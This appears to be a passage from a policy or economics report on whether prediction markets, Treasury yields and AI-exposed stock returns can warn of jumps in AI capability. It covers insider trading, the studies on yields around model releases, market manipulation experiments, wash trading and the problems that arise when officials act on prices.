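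Kalshi, which the CFTC regulates, already had its own ban. Its Rule 5.17(y), quoted in Kalshi's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2026), bars insiders from trading on a contract if they have access to important non-public information about its subject. The rule also bars all employees of the contract's "source agency" from trading on that contract at all. Seward & Kissel's *When Content Becomes Confidential* defines a source agency as essentially the source of the information that decides who gets paid. For Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI model, that would be Arena, so Arena's employees could not trade on it even if they had never seen an unpublished vote.

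Kalshi fined and suspended an editor who worked for the YouTuber MrBeast for insider trading on markets about his videos. Its surveillance team had noticed the editor's "near-perfect trading success on markets with low odds", according to CBS News' *Kalshi fines and suspends MrBeast employee for insider trading*. By August 2026, Kalshi had also said it would ask traders where they work before letting them trade certain contracts vulnerable to insiders. More employers are also extending their bans on trading shares with confidential information to prediction markets.

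Polymarket's international platform is harder to police because its traders are anonymous. The company says it monitors suspicious activity and has referred dozens of wallets to the authorities. It also points out that its blockchain keeps a public record of trades, which is how outsiders found AlphaRaccoon.

### Should insiders be allowed to bet?

Defenders of insider trading argue that it serves the purpose of these markets, because people check the price of a release contract to learn when the product is coming, and an employee's bet brings that price closer to the truth. "Insider trading just accelerates the truth faster", said Tre Upshaw, who created Insider Finder and sometimes bets his own money on the trades it flags. The platforms also seemed to welcome informed bets at first.

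The traders on the other side of those bets pay for the information. If they expect to lose to insiders, they will offer worse prices or leave, and a market with little trading is a poor source of warnings. Defenders of insider trading tend to overlook this harm because they judge the practice one contract at a time. Companies also lose control of their announcements. Prosecutors say Google kept its search list secret partly because early disclosure could have reduced media interest and advertising revenue.

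Insider bets could also reveal AI secrets to people who would misuse them. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that if speculators can follow insider bets in real time, so can foreign militaries and intelligence agencies. They could learn about a powerful unreleased model the same way. The collective wants Polymarket to verify every trader's identity and withhold payouts on suspicious trades during an investigation, but it argues that only bans on the riskiest markets would be enough. A ban on AI contracts would completely remove the early signal, including any information that outsiders had contributed.

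Stopping insiders from betting on today's contracts would deprive the public of little information, because their bets have mostly revealed launch dates a few days early. The loss would be larger if someone created a busy market on what unreleased models can do, since staff might know the answer weeks or months before release. A government could get such information more reliably by requiring companies to report it than by relying on employees to risk prison by betting on it.

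Enforcement also makes a flat price weaker evidence that nothing is happening, because staff who know about a capability jump may be afraid to trade. This applies more to Kalshi, which has employment checks, than to Polymarket's international platform, where a determined insider can still open a new wallet.

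## Stock and bond prices around AI releases

Contracts on AI launches mostly provide information about launch dates, and few people trade them. The market for US government bonds is far larger, and AI companies don't decide what those bonds pay. Bond prices should still change if investors come to believe that AI will soon transform the economy, because a bond's price depends on how much investors value money they will receive in 10 or 30 years.

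### Why AI should affect interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting either rapid growth or catastrophe should raise it. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases people lend less, so real interest rates rise.

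Economists often write this relationship as a formula, known in its basic form as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg + δ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, g is expected growth in consumption, and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would make money worthless. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of catastrophe, the real rate is 3%. Chow and colleagues define the good version of transformative AI as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, which would push the rate above 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would add one percentage point.

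Some government bonds make payments that rise with inflation, so their yields are real interest rates. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on these bonds tended to come before faster growth. In surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries, higher expected growth was also associated with higher long-term real rates. None of those countries has had anything like 30% growth, so applying the result to transformative AI is a large extrapolation.

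Share prices are harder to interpret than real interest rates. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. The risk of extinction would lower share prices. Because share prices could rise or fall overall, Chow and colleagues recommend watching real interest rates.

In a January 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. In either case, bonds would be a useful alarm only if yields moved at the right time and in a predictable direction when AI advanced.

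### Bond yields around 30 releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such moves. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They found that yields fell, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. At some maturities the average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields stayed lower for about six weeks.

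The fall in yields began 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before the release. Some people had access to new models before release. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week early, and government institutes in the US and UK tested OpenAI's o1 before it came out. The early fall is therefore compatible with leaks, but nobody has shown that the testers or anyone they told traded bonds.

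Many of the releases came close together, including 16 of the 30 in 2025, so the same day could be five days after one release and ten days before another. To account for this, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that estimates a typical yield change for each day before and after a release. If a day falls near two releases, the regression treats its yield change as the sum of the two typical changes. Adding up the daily estimates gives the total change over the window.

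They then used a permutation test to check how easily chance could produce such a fall. They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days as fake release dates, each with the same number of dates per calendar year as the real set, and reran the regression on each one. If 1% of the random sets produced a fall as large as the real one, the p-value would be about 0.02, because the test doubles that share to allow for large moves in either direction.

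Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 bond yields at once, so at least one was likely to look unusual by chance. They corrected for this by comparing the most extreme result among the 12 with the most extreme result in each random set. The table gives the corrected p-values. A 15-day window runs from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it.

| Releases | 15-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
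| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 around which the Metaculus date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 around which the Metaculus date moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The evidence from all 30 releases together is suggestive but not strong. The result is significant at the usual 5% level only in the shorter window, and the study's baseline was the longer one. Correcting for testing two windows doubles the smaller p-value to 0.078.

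Splitting the releases by how the Metaculus date moved gives more convincing evidence. Andrews and Farboodi took the median forecast for general AI, the series that swung between 2030 and 2033, and checked which way it had moved around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. At least for longer-term bonds, the fall remained after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. Removing any single release made little difference, but removing some combinations of two or three would have made the result statistically insignificant. One of the releases was on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when many other things could have moved bond yields.

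The permutation test assumes that release dates are random within each year, which would be wrong if, say, one company's launch prompted its rivals to hurry. A second test kept the release dates fixed and shifted the entire yield series by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test requires yield data from well after the last release, so it excluded releases after 7 July 2025. The corrected p-values rose to 0.080 and 0.150 for all releases, and to 0.030 and 0.120 for those with an earlier Metaculus date.

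Even a solid result would be about model releases rather than capability jumps. The 30 dates include the releases of Google's Bard, the first version of xAI's Grok, and GPT-4.1, which was well behind the best model of the time. They exclude Claude Mythos Preview because the sample ends two months before Anthropic began using it.

### Open models and the opposite result

Nearly all the models in that sample are closed, meaning users can reach them only through the company's service. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed. Over a 15-day window, the 30-year yield fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When Björkegren pooled all 47, the effect was close to zero.

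The statistical evidence for the gap between open and closed models was stronger than for the rise around open models alone. In some checks, that rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Björkegren also split the releases by the model's Arena score, its distance from the best model of the time, the shift in the Metaculus date and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these splits showed a clear difference.

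Andrews and Farboodi found that the direction of the Metaculus shift mattered a lot, but Björkegren found that it didn't. Their different samples may explain much of the disagreement. Metaculus forecasts moved in similar ways around open and closed releases, so a group of releases chosen only by the Metaculus shift will include both types. If yields rise around one type and fall around the other, the effects will partly cancel. Björkegren also split releases by both openness and forecast shift. Among closed models, yields seemed to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier, as in Andrews and Farboodi's study, but the estimates were extremely imprecise.

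Andrews and Farboodi also reran their analysis after adding 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Yields still fell around releases with an earlier Metaculus date, but the result was statistically weaker. This doesn't settle the disagreement, since closed releases still made up about two-thirds of the larger sample.

Bond yields are harder to use as an early warning because the direction they are expected to move depends on whether the coming model is open, meaning anyone can download it, or closed. An analyst who sees yields fall would have to know which type is coming before deciding whether the fall fits the pattern. If releases of both types are due within the same few weeks, as often happened in 2025, the effects may cancel out.

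### What does a fall in yields mean?

Andrews and Farboodi estimate that an average release lowered long-term real interest rates, for periods starting ten years ahead, by about 0.098 percentage points. Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that investors either lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 points, with γ set to 2, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points.

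These numbers become implausible when added up. Thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.47 percentage points a year, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions restrictive. Björkegren's near-zero pooled effect could partly resolve the problem, because open releases may have undone much of the fall.

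Andrews and Farboodi ruled out one explanation, that yields fell only because investors thought an extreme outcome had become less likely. They compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones that pay out on the same date. A change in the chance that money becomes worthless before that date would move both prices in the same proportion, so their ratio would stay the same. But ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones at maturities of about nine years and longer, so something else must have changed too, perhaps expected inflation.

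Several economists have proposed reasons why good news about AI could lower yields. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, argues that faster growth makes government debt safer. Official US budget estimates imply that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue but saves only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth has the reverse effect. By the paper's calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would raise the value of US debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points.

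In an earlier sample of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by nine basis points over 15 days. By Kung and Paron's figures, that fall would mean investors had raised their growth forecast by roughly 0.01 points, but in the simple model a fall of about the same size implies that they cut it by 0.049 points instead.

There is some evidence against the fiscal explanation. If investors thought US debt had become safer, the price of insurance against a US default should also have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it mostly followed its normal path around releases. The test is not decisive, because default is only one way government finances can affect yields.

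Ricardo Caballero's explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, is that rich households save a larger share of their money than others do. If gains from AI go mainly to people who are already wealthy, total saving rises and interest rates fall, even if everyone expects the economy to grow.

Caleb Maresca of New York University reaches a similar result in a different way. In the model described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, and the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may end up with less to spend. But Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that expecting transformative AI would substantially raise interest rates. In that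 model, households control AI labour in proportion to their wealth when the technology arrives. Reasonable-looking assumptions can thus lead to either a rise or a fall in interest rates, which is a good reason not to base an alarm on either.

The difference between open and closed models fits best with explanations about who gains. Björkegren suggests that a closed model may concentrate profits in a few companies, while an open one may spread them or lead many firms to borrow and invest. The fiscal explanation fits less well, because it would have to account for why open models make government debt less safe when they use much the same technology.

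Investment firms have seen the same pattern. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* attributes about half of the fall in yields around releases to a lower term premium, the extra return investors demand for long-term lending. Several of the rival explanations predict a lower term premium, so this finding doesn't distinguish between them.

None of these explanations accounts for yields falling when AI progress looks faster than expected but not rising when it looks slower. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "slower" releases weren't bad news overall. In another Metaculus forecast, the probability that AI will match human intelligence before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the 13 "slower" ones. Most of those changes came in 2022 and 2023. After that, the forecast was above 95% and had little room to rise.

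### Why an average effect is not an alarm

Suppose the ten-year yield typically changes by 6 basis points a day, and each day's change is independent of the others. The typical change over 30 trading days is then 6 × √30, or about 33 basis points. If a release lowers the yield by 10 basis points on average, that effect is small by comparison. The table shows how often an alarm would sound in that case, assuming the changes follow a bell curve.

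| Alarm sounds if the yield falls by at least | Windows without a release | Windows with a release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 basis points | 38% | 50% |
| 20 basis points | 27% | 38% |
| 50 basis points | 6% | 11% |

No threshold works well. The lowest gives a false alarm in more than a third of ordinary windows, and the highest misses almost nine in ten releases.

The permutation test leads to the same conclusion without an assumption about daily changes, because it uses the Federal Reserve's yield data directly. For the ten-year Treasury bond in the 30-day window, the uncorrected p-value was 0.04, so the average fall was about two standard errors from normal. Averaging over 30 releases reduces the noise by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so the effect is less than 0.4 of the typical swing in a single window. The 15-day result is stronger, at half a typical swing or slightly more, but almost a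 third of ordinary windows could show a fall that large. These figures are rough because many of the windows overlap.

Moves larger than the average release effect are common. The ten-year yield reached 5.34% around the start of October 2026, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By 15 October, about two weeks later, it had fallen 24 basis points to 5.10%. Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) reports that nine of those basis points came on the last day.

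Yardeni blamed doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. The bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week. The research firm Gartner had estimated that operators of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by 2030, against projected revenue of $3.6 trillion. If Yardeni is right, bad news about the AI business lowered yields, as impressive new models seem to have done in the earlier data. An official who saw only the nine-point fall could not tell whether investors had become more or less optimistic about AI.

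Other news often moves yields too. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after US tariff announcements and after the start of the war between the US and Iran. On 6 November 2026, a jobs report exceeded expectations by 95,000 jobs and the two-year yield rose five basis points.

### The high yields of 2026

Chow and colleagues' theory applies to the level of real rates as well as to sudden changes in them. Yields rose to a 24-year high during a year of very fast AI progress, which might suggest that investors had begun to price in transformative AI.

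Some analysts think AI has contributed to the rise in bond yields. A strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank said that rising long-term yields might reflect an expected productivity boom (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. They considered inflation and government deficits the main causes.

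The housing economist Tom Lawler compared three models of the rise in ten-year yields. He found that most of it came from higher expected short-term rates and that compensation for inflation had barely changed, according to EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026). Chow and colleagues would predict higher real rates from expected growth, but real rates would also have risen if investors had expected the central bank to keep rates high for other reasons.

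Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used the fall in technology shares after the November midterm elections to test whether the AI boom had pushed up long-term yields. If it had, yields should have dropped when investors began to worry about limits on data centres. Brooks found essentially no effect and concluded that growing public debt was the main cause of the high yields. The test covers one week and concerns the cost and pace of construction, so it is weak evidence about whether investors expect more capable AI. However, the result makes it harder to treat the level of yields as a forecast of AI progress.

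A yield of 5.34% is also far below what the Ramsey rule implies for 30% growth. The yield alone doesn't show whether investors consider such growth very unlikely, think it is far away, or haven't thought about it.

### Did bonds or Metaculus move first?

The link between yields and the Metaculus date could be useful if one reliably moved before the other. Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus to be slower than the bond market because Metaculus isn't a betting market.

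The data can't show whether yields or forecasts moved first, because both changes were measured over the same window. Suppose that from 15 trading days before a release to 15 trading days after it, the ten-year yield falls by 12 basis points and the Metaculus date moves six months earlier. Yields might have fallen ten days before the release and forecasts moved five days after it, or forecasts might have moved first. A rumour could also have moved both on the same afternoon. The measured changes would be the same in all three cases.

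Comparing the sizes of the changes also doesn't show the order of events. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the 30 releases by the shift in the Metaculus date and by the change in yields, and found a correlation of 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds over the 15-day window. Larger moves towards an earlier date tended to go with larger falls in yields. Over the 30-day window, the correlation dropped to 0.17 and was no longer statistically significant.

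A better test would check whether the change in yields during the 15 days before a release predicts the change in the forecast during the 15 days after it, and whether earlier forecast changes predict later yield changes. If only the first were true, bond yields would be the better early warning. With 30 releases, many of them close together, the result would probably still be uncertain.

Using the same window also means that an analyst cannot apply the split in real time. Whether a release belongs with the 17 or the 13 depends on what Metaculus users do in the three weeks after it. By then the model is public and other people have tested it.

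### Shares of companies exposed to AI

A broad stock index is not much help in detecting jumps in AI capability. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, around the 30 releases. They found none in Nvidia's share price either, even though most leading AI companies depend on its chips. A stronger model may help some companies and hurt others, and traders may have already expected the release.

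Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, instead compared companies with each other. They used data from the model-access service OpenRouter on 380 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to measure how fast AI use grew each week from January 2024 to April 2026. They then estimated how strongly each company's share price tended to rise in weeks when AI use grew quickly, and sorted the companies into five groups by this exposure.

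The most exposed companies are not always the obvious ones. In the S&P 500, the advertising software company AppLovin ranked highest and the travel company Expedia was also near the top, while the chip designer AMD and the vaccine maker Moderna were among the lowest. High-technology companies averaged close to zero. An analyst who only watched a basket of well-known AI shares would therefore be measuring something other than exposure.

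Borri and colleagues examined 29 releases from what they call frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 from other developers. From five trading days before a frontier release to ten days after it, the most exposed group outperformed the least exposed by up to about 3.5%. For the other releases, the gap reached only about 2%. The larger response to frontier releases suggests that investors were reacting to the models themselves, not just to any AI announcement.

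Roughly half of the 3.5% gap seems to have opened before the frontier releases, since the most exposed companies gained 1.7% more than the least exposed from the release day to five trading days later. This is the best sign of lead time in the stock data, but the lead is only a few days, and companies often hint at launches in advance, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Borri and colleagues did not measure lead time against the first public report.

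The 1.7% also looks less impressive compared with an ordinary week. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by about 0.6% a week, roughly a third of the gap after a release. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices reduced the 1.7% to 0.9%, which was significant only at the 10% level. When Borri and colleagues removed the weeks with frontier releases, exposed companies still gained an extra 0.34% a week. Much of the gain therefore built up steadily between releases, and that part would be of little use as a warning of any particular model.

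The study also calculates exposure from the past 13 weeks of returns, so the list of companies keeps changing. A government with OpenRouter's data could update the list each week. The resulting basket of stocks would rise somewhat before and after major launches, but it would also rise many times for unrelated reasons. The study reports average gains but not false alarms, so we can't tell from it how often an important model would follow a sudden rise in the basket.

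### DeepSeek and the week-long delay

The best-known market reaction to an AI model came a week after the model's release. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its open-weight reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, a one-day record, and reporters attributed the fall to R1. Björkegren cites the case as an example of how long investors can take to understand a release.

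The first of those dates was a US public holiday, so the stock market had four full trading days between the release and the fall. Investors could read about the model and try it throughout that time. DeepSeek had also launched an early version, R1-Lite, on 20 November 2024, 68 days before Nvidia's fall. Nvidia's share price fell seven days after the release of R1, so its lead time was minus seven days.

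The fall alerted people who had missed the release and probably brought DeepSeek to the attention of many officials, but it was a misleading measure of capability. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models four months earlier, so the idea behind R1 was not new. Investors mainly worried that if good models were cheap to build, AI companies would need fewer of Nvidia's chips. The $589 billion was an estimate of lost future profits at one supplier, and a much more capable model that needed more chips could have raised that supplier's share price.

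The spending boom continued despite the fear that cheap models would end it. By October 2026, Yardeni described building AI infrastructure as a major engine of US economic growth. Nvidia's fall came too late to warn of R1 and was a poor forecast of later AI spending.

The falls in data-centre debt prices in October 2026 and technology shares that November had even less to do with new capabilities. An alarm set to detect sudden drops in AI-related prices would have falsely signalled a more capable model both times. It's too early to judge whether the October sellers were right, because that depends on revenue through 2030.

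## Manipulation, and what happens when officials respond to a price

The evidence so far has come from numbers that no government had promised to act on. Once officials rely on a price, some people have a reason to distort it, and traders have to predict what officials will do as well as how the technology will develop. In 2003 the US government cancelled a planned market on political events in the Middle East. Soon afterwards, the economist Joseph Stiglitz wrote that manipulation of such a market could create "a false sense of security or an equally false sense of alarm".

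### How long a false price lasts

Early experiments were reassuring about manipulation. *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market* (Hanson, Oprea and Porter, 2006) tested a market in which some traders earned a bonus for pushing the price up. The other traders allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and prices stayed as accurate as they were without the bonus.

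A manipulator can make a price more accurate. Suppose an event has a 30% chance and someone pushes its contract to 40 cents. Anyone who knows the true chance can sell at 40 cents and expect to gain 10 cents per contract, at the manipulator's expense. The prospect of such gains motivates people to research the question. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) shows in a mathematical model that greater uncertainty about what price the manipulator wants can improve accuracy on average. If traders can guess which way the manipulator will push the price, they allow for it when they trade.

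The argument depends on informed traders noticing the false price and having enough money to correct it. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) found in another laboratory experiment that well-funded manipulators could mislead people who relied on the price.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports the best test outside the laboratory, a field experiment on 817 Manifold markets, 103 of them about AI. In each market, the researchers randomly chose whether to bet the price up five points, bet it down five points, or do nothing. The bets contained no information, so any lasting effect on the price was an error. The table shows the average price gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

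| Time after the bets | Gap |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| One week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days, markets still open | 5.9 points |

After two months, a typical market was still about three points from where it would have been without the bet. Each bet cost at most 200 units of Manifold's play money, or about $2, and was large enough to trigger an alarm set for a five-point move.

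Manifold later introduced contracts that paid in a currency users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them with four-point pushes, betting under $16 on average. The gap shrank from 8 points to 4.6 in six days. Prices may have corrected faster than with play money, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Having more traders helped prices recover. Traders undid 33% of the push within a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, compared with 17% in other markets. An outside forecast may also help. Traders undid 47% of the push where Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, although that difference was significant only at the 10% level.

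The persistence makes sense if traders treat the price as evidence. In the researchers' simulation, 11 traders with widely spread beliefs undid only 40% of a five-point push, and 61 traders undid 82%. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, they undid none of it. In a much older experiment at racetracks, the effect of false bets vanished within about 20 minutes, perhaps because bettors broadly agreed on what the odds should be. Few people have such a firm idea of the right price for an unprecedented AI advance.

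Long-dated contracts are probably even easier to distort. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded questions that would resolve after 2025 because few other platforms host such long-running markets, but they accept that these markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Suppose the true chance of general AI by a date nine years away is 30%, and someone pushes the contract to 40 cents. A trader who buys No for 60 cents would receive 70 cents on average, a return of 1.7% a year. Ten-year US government bonds paid about 5% in October 2026. Unless the platform pays interest on the stake, the contract would have to reach about 55 cents before buying No returned as much as the bond.

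These were single, fairly small pushes. A determined manipulator could bet repeatedly, but a very large price move might look implausible and attract more opposition. It is also unclear how far the results apply to contracts with millions of dollars at stake. Moving the price of such a contract costs more, but so does moving it back, and traders may take an expensive bet as a sign of inside knowledge.

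### Who would want to move an AI forecast

A start-up looking for investors could buy contracts on its own model reaching the top of a leaderboard, then quote the odds in its pitch. Politicians have long bet on themselves for similar reasons. Campaigners for stricter rules might want a high price on an AI disaster, and companies that oppose those rules might want a low one. If officials publish a threshold, a developer's rivals have the strongest motive to manipulate the price, because briefly pushing it above the threshold might delay the developer's release. They would lose money on the contract but could gain far more from the delay.

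Submitting a forecast on Metaculus is free, so a manipulator needs accounts instead of money. On the general AI question, one person with 44 accounts could move the median a long way, unless Metaculus noticed.

Traders can also change the result that a contract settles on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that traders did this in very short contracts and profited mostly at the expense of small investors. The practice largely disappeared in contracts lasting 15 minutes. AI contracts run much longer, but those based on Arena's rankings depend on visitors' votes, which a trader might try to influence. If that succeeded, the price would correctly predict a misleading ranking.

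In experiments reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), managers who suspected manipulation relied too little on the price and chose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated it.

### Trades that only look like trades

Trusting only busy markets may not protect an analyst from distorted prices, because some trading volume is fake. In wash trading, someone buys and sells without changing their overall position, for example by trading between two accounts they own. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched Polymarket for groups of accounts that traded almost entirely with each other. According to the cryptocurrency site COIN360, the paper estimated that about 25% of the platform's volume over three years was probably wash trading, with a peak near 60% in December 2024. Polymarket charged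 no trading fees, and some users may have hoped that a high volume would earn them free tokens later.

*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) gives a much lower figure, a median of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. It counted only accounts that traded with themselves and pairs that quickly reversed a trade, so it would miss larger rings. A median across markets can also be low if most of the fake volume is in a few of them. The 25% figure was an estimate, not a definitive count, its researchers told Fortune (2025).

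Wash trading doesn't have to change the price, but it makes a thin market look busy. In a month when 60% of volume was fake, a contract with $1 million in reported trading would have had only $400,000 in real trading. Wash trading can also create a false price move. If buyers offer 5 cents and sellers ask 15, one person with two accounts can trade at 6 cents and then at 14, and the chart will show an eight-point rise.

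### When acting on a price makes it wrong

Honest traders can also produce a misleading price if they expect officials to respond to it. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if an AI system causes a serious cyberattack by June. The risk is 0.6 if officials do nothing. They promise to step in whenever the price is above 0.5, and everyone knows that intervening would cut the risk to 0.1.

| Price | What officials do | Resulting risk | The price is |
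|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Step in | 0.1 | Too high |
| 0.5 | Nothing | 0.6 | Too low |
| 0.1 | Nothing | 0.6 | Too low |

Every price above 0.5 is too high, and every other price is too low. Traders who understand the rule can't settle on any price.

*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) identified this problem for central banks. Suppose a bank wants 2% inflation and raises interest rates whenever private forecasters expect more. If the policy works perfectly, forecasters will always expect 2%, so the bank can no longer use their forecasts to decide where to set rates. The paper proved that strictly targeting such forecasts is usually inconsistent with traders and forecasters having correct expectations. It concluded that a central bank still needs its own model of the economy.

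In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) studied the same problem for anyone who uses a security's price to decide whether to intervene, such as a bank supervisor. They found that a supervisor who already has good information can learn the rest from the price. If the supervisor's information is poor, no consistent price exists. They interpret this as a breakdown of trade, because dealers would lose money at any price they offered.

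In the cyberattack example, officials could try to make the price accurate by acting only some of the time when it is exactly 0.5. If the risk were 0.6 without action and 0.1 with it, acting with a probability of 20% would make the overall risk 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, which matches the price. But if the risk without action were 0.9, they would have to act half the time at the same price. They would therefore need to know the underlying risk already, which is what they wanted to learn from the price.

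Some evidence of this effect comes from bank debt. Bond and colleagues cite a study in which the debt of weaker banks rose in price after unexpectedly poor examination results, presumably because investors expected supervisors to force improvements. Someone looking only at the price would have thought those banks had become healthier.

Expected intervention can also keep informed people from trading. Suppose the cyberattack contract stands at 30 cents, and a trader learns that the risk without action is 60%. The trader could expect to profit from buying if officials did nothing, but if the purchase pushes the price above 50 cents, they will step in and the contract will be worth only 10 cents. The trader therefore does better not to buy. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows in a model that this weaker incentive to trade can make prices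 less informative.

A successful response also distorts the record used to judge the signal. Suppose officials act on 100 warnings of events that each had a 0.6 probability of happening without a response, and they prevent about 50 of the 60 or so that would have happened. About ten events will still happen, so the signal's precision will appear to be 10% instead of about 60%.

### Which AI contracts are exposed

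The danger is greatest when someone can see the price and then change the outcome before the contract settles.

| The contract pays if | Who could respond to the price | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes a serious incident by June | Officials, AI companies and potential victims | High |
| A company releases a new model by June | The company, or a regulator able to delay it | High |
| A company announces general AI this year | The company, which chooses its words and timing | High |
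| Some model reaches a given test score this year | Developers, by changing how much they invest | Low over weeks, higher over years |
| A model already in use inside a company can do a given task | Nobody can change the fact | Very low |

A contract on an existing capability is therefore the safest of these to use as an alarm, because officials can restrict the model after seeing the price without changing what it was able to do. The contract still needs a test that someone will carry out and publish. If a high price leads the company to cancel the test or keep the result secret, the response to the price can again affect how the contract resolves.

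Some responses to a forecast make it come true. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of releasing a model by June, but will hurry if customers expect it to, raising the chance to 70%. If customers expect a release whenever the price is above 0.5, then a price of 0.3 or 0.7 would be correct. A manipulator who pushes the price past 0.5 could cause an earlier launch and profit from the bet.

### Possible remedies

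One proposal is a contract that refunds everyone if officials intervene. In the cyberattack example, such a contract could trade at 0.6 and stay correct, because traders would no longer have to predict the government's response. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions more generally, because decision-makers cannot learn from an unconditional probability what their choices would change.

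Conditional contracts have two weaknesses. If officials always act on a price above 0.5, the contract is cancelled whenever the danger is high, so traders earn nothing for being right. Officials may also act on private information, which can distort the price. Suppose traders think a model is equally likely to carry a risk of 0.9 or 0.3, and officials will find out which and stop the model only if the risk is 0.9. The average risk without action is 0.6, but the bets will stand only if the risk is 0.3, so the contract will trade at 0.3 and make inaction look safer than it is.

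Bond and colleagues suggest adding a second contract that pays if officials step in. Suppose the contract on a cyberattack trades at 10 cents. If the intervention contract trades near one dollar, traders see a serious danger and expect officials to deal with it. If it trades near zero, they see little danger. In the model, officials can then choose the right action however little they know. This assumes that traders know the underlying risk perfectly. The contract also requires a public, verifiable intervention, so a private phone call asking a company to delay a release would not qualify.

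Officials could instead commit to a gradual response. If they stepped in with a probability equal to the price, an underlying risk of 0.6 would give a correct price of about 0.4, and a risk of 0.9 would give about 0.5. The price would be informative again, but officials would fail to act on a 90% risk about half the time. In Bond and colleagues' model, committing to a rule based on the price similarly restores a consistent price but prevents officials from always acting as they would like.

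Publishing what officials know can help when their information is fairly good. But a bank may give supervisors less access if it expects them to publish what they find, and an AI company might likewise give outside evaluators less access. For most uses, it is probably better to invest in evaluators who can test the models directly. Officials could then check what a price move means before acting on it.

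### One price, many copies

A move that appears in several forecasts at once can be weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters may be copying each other. For example, a journalist might quote a Polymarket price, Metaculus users might read the article and revise their forecasts, and AI forecasters might find the article and the revised forecasts in a web search. Trading bots may copy the price within seconds.

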